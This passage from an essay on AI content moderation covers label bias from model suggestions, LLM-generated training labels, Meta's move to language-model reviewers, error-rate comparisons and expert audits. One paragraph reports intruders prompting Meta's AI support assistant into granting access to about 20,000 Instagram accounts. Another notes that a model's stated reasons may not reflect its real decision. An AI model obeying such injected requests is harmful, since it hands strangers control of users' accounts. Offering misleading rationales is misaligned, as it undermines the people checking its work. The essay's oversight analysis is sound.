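*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 people who tagged quotations from community discussions, mainly about vaccines and the pandemic. Five people tagged each quotation, and the majority determined its labels. The overlap with GPT-4's labels was 40% when people worked alone and 81–87% when others saw GPT-4's suggestions first. Those who saw the suggestions felt more confident but didn't work any faster.

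Measured against the labels of people who had worked alone, GPT-4 had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.47. The same answers scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had read GPT-4's suggestions. The number of quotations assigned to one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

These were crowd workers doing a subjective task, and some suggestions may have corrected their mistakes. In the Snapchat experiment described earlier, tags didn't significantly change professional moderators' accuracy. A platform therefore needs to test its own reviewers by hiding the suggestion on a random share of posts. Suppose reviewers agree with the classifier on 95% of 500 posts when they see its suggestion, and on 80% of another 500 when they don't. Seeing the suggestion raised agreement by 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points. Experts who don't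 see any suggestions can then judge a sample from both groups to find out which labels are better. Labels for the test set should always come from people who worked without suggestions.

### Labels from an old rule

Rule changes such as the one on "shaheed" also leave outdated labels in existing data, and *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes that relabelling that data is often impractical.

To detect outdated labels, a platform can randomly sample old ones and ask reviewers to judge the posts again under the current rule, without seeing the earlier label. Some labels will change because reviewers are inconsistent, so the platform also needs to re-review a comparison group of equally old posts that the new rule doesn't affect. If 40% of the labels change in the first group and 5% in the second, the new rule probably accounts for about 35 of the 40 percentage points.

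If the company recorded which rule each reviewer applied, it can relabel only the posts that the change might affect. If those account for 20,000 of a million labels, relabelling them at a minute each takes about 330 hours, compared with almost 17,000 for the whole set. Dobi and colleagues write that Pinterest keeps track of the versions of its policies and periodically relabels older samples so that its figures remain comparable. A company also has to update its test set, or a classifier that correctly applies the new rule will appear to have got worse.

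### Labels from another model

Engineers increasingly have a language model label posts, then train a smaller, cheaper classifier on those labels. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation of Text Classifier* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 produced better labels than human annotators on four of five kinds of task, at about a twentieth of the cost.

The low base rate also makes the model's violation labels unreliable as training data. Suppose the model labels a million posts, of which 1,000 are violations. It recognises 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent posts. It then labels 900 real violations and 999 innocent posts as violations, so more than half of the new classifier's examples of violations are wrong.

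If engineers know those two error rates from a human check, they can correct the total. With a measured share of violations *m*, a false positive rate *f* and a recall *r*, the true share is

(*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

which here turns the measured 0.19% back into 0.1%. Dobi and colleagues describe this correction for Pinterest's prevalence figures. It doesn't identify which 999 labels are wrong, though, so it can rescue a statistic but not a training set. For training, people would have to review the 1,899 posts that the model labelled as violations, which takes about 32 hours. The 100 violations it missed would remain among the acceptable examples.

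A second model's agreement with the first is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, Llama's F1 score was 0.44 against the labels of people who had worked alone, but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. The two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with people, so they probably shared some mistakes, or at least some interpretations that the people didn't share.

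Engineers can check for inherited mistakes by comparing both the labelling model and the classifier trained on it with labels from people who have seen neither model's answers. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical procedure for deciding whether a model can justifiably replace human annotators. For moderation, the test should use a random sample of live traffic plus extra high-scoring posts, with the results weighted to correct for the extra posts. Engineers should look first at the posts where the two models agree with each other but people disagree with them. If the classifier matches the labelling model on 96% of posts but matches people on only 80%, it has learned the labelling model's mistakes, and more labels from the same model won't correct them.

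## Can language models take over the reviewers' work?

Companies now use language models to decide cases as well as to label training data. By June 2026, models had reportedly taken over about half the review requests that people at Meta used to handle. Whether that is wise depends on how the models' mistakes compare with people's, and on whether anyone would notice if the models got worse.

### How a language model reviews a post

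A classifier gives only a score to the television station's report that includes an armed group's film. A language model receives the written rule, the video and any context the company supplies, and it returns a decision and, if asked, a reason.

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to turn a video into something the model can process. The researchers work for Zefr, which helps advertisers avoid appearing next to unsuitable videos. Their software collected each video's title, description and thumbnail, transcribed the speech, and took a still frame at each change of shot in the first minute. (Google's Gemini models received the video itself.) It sent this material to the model with an instruction to act as an expert moderator and answer yes or no to a question based on one rule, such as whether the video features alcohol. Ordinary code then combined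 the answers, so that a single "yes" about drugs, alcohol or tobacco put the video in that category.

For the station's report, the questions might be whether the video contains footage made by a listed group and whether the speaker presents that footage as news. A company that allows news reports would remove the video only if it contained such footage and the speaker didn't present it as news. The model can apply such an exception without retraining, but it still can't use facts that nobody gives it, such as the fact that a nurse had asked Mark for the photographs of his son.

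A written reason is more useful than a score of 0.93. The person handling the appeal can check whether there is a newsreader in the video, and the station can answer the argument. But the model generates the reason too, and it may not describe what led to the decision. A model could react to the group's logo and then write a plausible paragraph about praise for terrorism. The station might disprove the whole paragraph and still have its next report removed because of the logo.

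Engineers can test a language model's stated reason for a decision by changing the fact it mentions and running the model again. Suppose the model's stated reason for keeping a news report up is that the newsreader explains the footage. If the decision stays the same after engineers delete the newsreader's words, that reason was incomplete at best. People also give reasons that didn't drive their decisions, but nobody can check this by having a reviewer judge a thousand slightly different versions of a video.

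Language models may treat text from a user as an instruction, a weakness that ordinary classifiers mostly lack. Intruders gained access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts by prompting Meta's AI support assistant to grant it, according to Social Media Today (2026). Meta says it has fixed the fault, and the assistant wasn't making moderation decisions. But a model that reviews posts also has to read text by people who want to mislead it.

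### Meta's transition

Meta said in a May 2025 integrity report that language models were beginning to operate "beyond that of human performance for select policy areas", as quoted by WYSU (2025), a US public radio station.

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that these systems are built on large language models and that Accenture is one of the vendors. Meta employs thousands of contract reviewers and didn't say how many it would cut, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*.

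Meta wants the models to take on repetitive reviews of graphic content, as well as areas such as drug sales and scams where offenders keep changing their methods. It says the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered around 80 languages. People will still make the final decision on appeals against losing an account and will handle reports to the police.

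Those are sensible decisions to leave to people, but the list is short and omits appeals against the removal of a single post. EU law bars purely automated decisions on complaints, but elsewhere one model could remove the station's report and another could reject the appeal. Meta also says only that people will "play a key role" in reports to law enforcement, which could mean that someone reads each report or that someone designs the process.

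The Financial Times reported in June that language models had already replaced about half of all human review requests at Meta, and that the company planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Accounts of the article differ on when this replacement happened. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates it to 2025, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) gives no year, and Social Media Today writes that AI handles half of the tasks "now".

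Most of the change probably happened in 2026. In March, Meta was still describing experiments and early tests, and Bloomberg wrote that the company had only recently started testing the new tools. Meta is unlikely to have described its work that way if it had already replaced half of its human reviews in 2025. The safest claim is that models had taken over about half of those reviews by June 2026.

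Meta says that in its tests the models make 13% fewer errors than people and find 10% more violations. These gains are modest compared with the early results for adult sexual solicitation that it published in March. The March examples were presumably among the best, and other areas must have improved much less or even got worse.

As with Meta's pooled precision figure, a 13% overall improvement is compatible with much lower accuracy in a small category. Suppose that people make 100,000 errors on a set of posts, 5,000 of them on terrorist content. If models make 44% more errors on terrorist content and 16% fewer on everything else, the total still falls by 13%. Neither account of the FT report breaks the figures down by rule. The results Meta published in March cover scams, adult solicitation and impersonation, but not terrorism or child exploitation.

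It would also help to know which people the models beat. The moderators in the Snapchat experiment varied widely in accuracy, so a model could make 13% fewer mistakes than the average moderator and still do far worse than the best. And if Meta's staff wrote the reference labels, the models may also have learned the staff's mistakes. According to heise online, the models' training data included human reviewers' past decisions on appeals.

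Some employees told the Financial Times that the rollout was too fast, that the models still block harmless posts or make them less visible, and that Meta lacks adequate measures of performance. Meta rejects the criticism, which it could answer by publishing the missing figures. The employees may fear for their jobs, but they are also among the few people who can see the mistakes. Meta also disputes that it is making the change to save money, although the savings could reach billions of dollars a year.

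Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. It is unclear from either account which model the 13% figure is for, and a good result for one model is little evidence of how well another will perform.

The results Meta has published since then don't compare models with people. In its report for the first half of 2026, Meta credits language models with reducing adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which would be a fall of more than a quarter. But Meta had also said it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models remove the nudity and label the sample used to measure it, any picture they wrongly classify as harmless will stay up and also be left out of the statistic. Precision, at least, held steady at just over 90%.

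TikTok was also cutting hundreds of jobs in a shift towards AI moderation, according to an October 2024 Reuters report cited in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. TikTok now makes about 97% of its removals automatically, but that figure doesn't separate language models from older classifiers or hash matching, so it doesn't show how many reviewers' decisions language models have taken over.

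### How models compare with people

Levi and colleagues tested six models and Zefr's professional reviewers on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The videos were in a dozen languages, with about a third in English. They were divided into three sets of 500, each used to test detection of one category: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; or children's content, which some advertisers must avoid. The false positive rates below follow from the precision and recall the paper gives for each category.

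| | Precision | Recall | Safe videos wrongly flagged | Cost for 1,500 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 98% | 23% | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 87% | 95% | 17% | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | 7% | $419 |
| Human reviewers | 98% | 97% | 2% | $974 |

In the paper's main comparison, the best models had an F1 score of 0.91 and people had 0.98, but Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged more than ten times as many safe videos as the reviewers did. More than half of the test videos were unsafe, so false positives would be a bigger problem on a platform where violations are rare. If one video in 10,000 broke the rules, Gemini would wrongly flag nearly a quarter of all uploads.

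The models were much cheaper than human reviewers. The Gemini models in the table cost two to four cents a video, compared with 65 cents for a person. A company could have Gemini 2.0 Flash screen the videos and people check only the ones it flags. If few videos were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, reviewing 1,500 videos this way would cost about $280 instead of $974, and the combined recall would be about 95%.

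GPT-4o did worst on death, injury and military conflict, the category closest to terrorist propaganda. It found only 64% of those videos, while people found 96%. The six models also made mistakes with context and with languages other than English. All six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as being about drugs, alcohol or tobacco, and two put a video about a lawn-care company called "grass dealer" in the same category. However, all six correctly classified a video featuring a fictional serial killer as violent, which the human reviewer had missed.

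The comparison favours the reviewers, because the reference labels came from their own team and a senior colleague checked only a sample of them. The models are also well out of date. Newer ones would probably do better, but the study doesn't show whether they would make fewer false positives or just different ones.

A tougher test uses a representative sample of posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* draws on every public tweet from one day in September 2022. Three native speakers labelled each of 540,000 tweets in eight languages, and 0.29% were hateful. GPT-5.1, which was not trained for the task, found a large share of the hateful tweets but had very low precision.

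The low base rate explains much of this. The best older classifiers had the same problem, often confusing hate with tweets that were merely offensive or that quoted hate to discuss it, much as moderation software confuses propaganda with news.

Those classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at deciding which ones were hateful. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Only one in 22 tweets in that group was hateful, compared with one in 345 among all tweets. In a simulation that also took early engagement into account, having people review the highest-ranked English tweets could prevent 80% of engagement with hate at a cost of about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. The paper concludes that people should make the moderation decisions, with software ranking the posts for them.

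That is a reasonable conclusion for hate speech and for a model working directly from a rule. It doesn't refute Meta's claims, because Meta trains its models on its own reviewers' decisions. The simulation also shows that platforms don't always have reviewers to replace. With the staff that X reported in 2023, posts in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have gone effectively unmoderated. A mediocre model could improve on that, although the models in this study did worst in languages from outside Europe.

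Models also differ more than a single accuracy figure suggests. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested 13 models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public test sets. The items included requests to chatbots, statements about ethnic and other groups, and descriptions of immoral acts.

| Model | Acceptable items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% |
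| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | 19% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% |

Most of these models are small ones that a large platform wouldn't choose, the test items are harder than typical posts, and no human moderators took the test. Still, a company that switched models without checking the new one could go from removing too much to missing half of the violations.

A company might want people to review only the cases in which the model is unsure. All six general-purpose models for which Hu analysed confidence scores were overconfident, though engineers could correct much of this by rescaling the scores. Rescaling doesn't change how a model's decisions rank by confidence, which is what matters most for choosing cases to review. Averaged over all possible amounts of human review, sending the least confident decisions to people would reduce the error rate on the rest from about 17% to 8% for Gemma, but only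 from 32% to 25% for OLMo, which was confident about too many of its mistakes.

Running the same model again won't help much either. When Hu repeated the tests with different random seeds, the error rates barely changed. Two human reviewers sometimes catch each other's mistakes, but a model that wrongly removes the station's report will probably reject the appeal too, unless it receives new information.

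### When YouTube sent its reviewers home

In spring 2020 the pandemic left YouTube with far fewer reviewers. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company let its software remove more videos without human review instead of removing only what the remaining reviewers had time to check. It deliberately accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

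YouTube removed about 11.4 million videos from April to June, according to International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation*. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that software first detected 95% of them. The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* gives the figures for appeals.

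| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | About half as many | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |

Users appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but they won twice as often in the later one, which suggests the removals had become less accurate. YouTube limited the damage to users' accounts by not issuing strikes for most removals that no person had reviewed.

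The increase in removals looks smaller when compared with the same quarter of 2019. YouTube removed almost 9 million videos in that quarter, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020), so removals rose only 27% over the year. MyJoyOnline reports that child safety accounted for a third of the removals in spring 2020, but that category included dares and challenges that might endanger children, so most of those videos may have had nothing to do with sexual abuse.

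We can learn little about today's language models from this episode. The software was older, YouTube chose to remove more of the doubtful videos, and people may have uploaded different things during a lockdown. YouTube also dropped the second review, whereas Meta is giving it to a different reviewer. Before the pandemic, YouTube's reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter. A language model could take over that job, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes as the classifier that flagged the videos.

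YouTube discovered the loss of accuracy partly because people still decided the appeals. If the software had decided those too, the reinstatement rate might have stayed at 25%, and the company could have wrongly concluded that accuracy hadn't fallen. People later returned to checking potentially harmful videos, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube removed twice as many videos after switch to AI moderation*.

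### Who checks the model when people stop reviewing?

Engineers judge a language model by comparing its decisions with people's. While people review posts every day, their work supplies new decisions for this comparison. Once the model takes over, engineers have only the old labels, which become a poorer test each month as propaganda, slang and the rules change. The model could then get worse at its job while its score on the old test stayed the same.

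The company also loses people who can recognize a correct decision. Meta compares its models with its most experienced reviewers, who presumably gained that experience by reviewing. If it stops hiring new reviewers, it will eventually have to find experts for this comparison elsewhere.

Hu checked 150 of the test labels by asking GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to label the items again. Cohen's kappa with the original labels was 0.89 for GPT-5.5 and 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.8, and kappa between the two models was 0.92. With only 150 items, the models' higher agreement with each other could easily be chance, but models may also agree because they share mistakes, as GPT-4 and Llama probably did.

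A better answer is to keep a small group of experts who label random samples without seeing the model's decisions. They would label far fewer posts than thousands of contractors do, and could spend more time on each one. The group's minimum size depends on what the company wants to know. The estimates below use 95% confidence and, for comparisons, an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Question, for one rule in one language | Labels needed | Hours at a minute each |
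|---|---|---|
| What is precision, to within 3 points, if it is near 90%? | 380 | 6 |
| Has precision fallen from 90% to 85% since last month? | 680 in each month | 23 |
| Does the model make 13% fewer errors than people who are wrong 10% of the time? | 7,900 for each | 260 |
| What is recall, to within 5 points, if it is near 80% and 0.29% of posts break the rule? | 85,000 | 1,400 |
| The same, if one post in 10,000 breaks the rule? | 2.5 million | 41,000 |

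The company would need only a small team to check precision. For ten rules in 20 languages, it would need labels for about 77,000 posts. If two experts each spent a minute on every post, the work would take 2,560 hours, or about five people working full time for a quarter. At three minutes per post, it would take 15 people.

Testing Meta's 13% claim separately for each rule would take more work because the difference is small. Having the model and the reviewers judge the same posts would reduce the number of labels needed. But Meta would have to keep enough ordinary reviewers for the comparison. Otherwise, it could show only that the model still beats the reviewers it had in 2026.

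The main difficulty is measuring recall, because hateful posts are rare. A random sample of 30,000 tweets, the number *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* uses for each language, contains about 87 hateful ones. If a model caught 80% of those, its estimated recall would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The same sample would contain only seven or eight examples of violent hate, and about three examples of any category that makes up one post in 10,000. Sampling more heavily from high-scoring posts reduces the work, but it may miss new kinds of propaganda that the model scores low.

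The experts' mistakes matter more when violations are rare. If an expert wrongly flags just 0.5% of acceptable tweets, she adds 150 false violations to the 87 real ones, and the model will seem to have missed many tweets that it judged correctly. A second expert should check every tweet that the first one flags, which adds only a few hours because so few are flagged.

A small expert group can therefore check what a model removes, but not everything it misses. The company still needs user reports, tips from police and researchers, and some routine human review of unfamiliar posts. It could permanently keep a random 0.2% of the model's decisions going to human reviewers. If the model makes a million decisions a day, that is 2,000 posts, or about 33 hours of work.

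Even when an audit of the most serious decisions finds no errors, there may still be many mistakes. If experts check 3,000 randomly chosen reports to the police and find nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, 660 of the 660,000 reports about interactions with children that Meta sent in late 2025 would be wrong. An audit can show that such errors are rare, but it doesn't stop the wrong reports from going out.

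Outsiders also need a way to check the experts, who work for the company they are assessing. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, who co-chair the Oversight Board, ask for independent oversight and regular audits. They also want Meta to publish how its models perform across different cultures and conflict zones. Meta could start by giving outside experts a random sample of the terrorist propaganda its models removed, together with the posts they cleared. It couldn't do the same with child abuse images, which few outsiders may lawfully see, so a regulator or a body such as NCMEC would have to check those.
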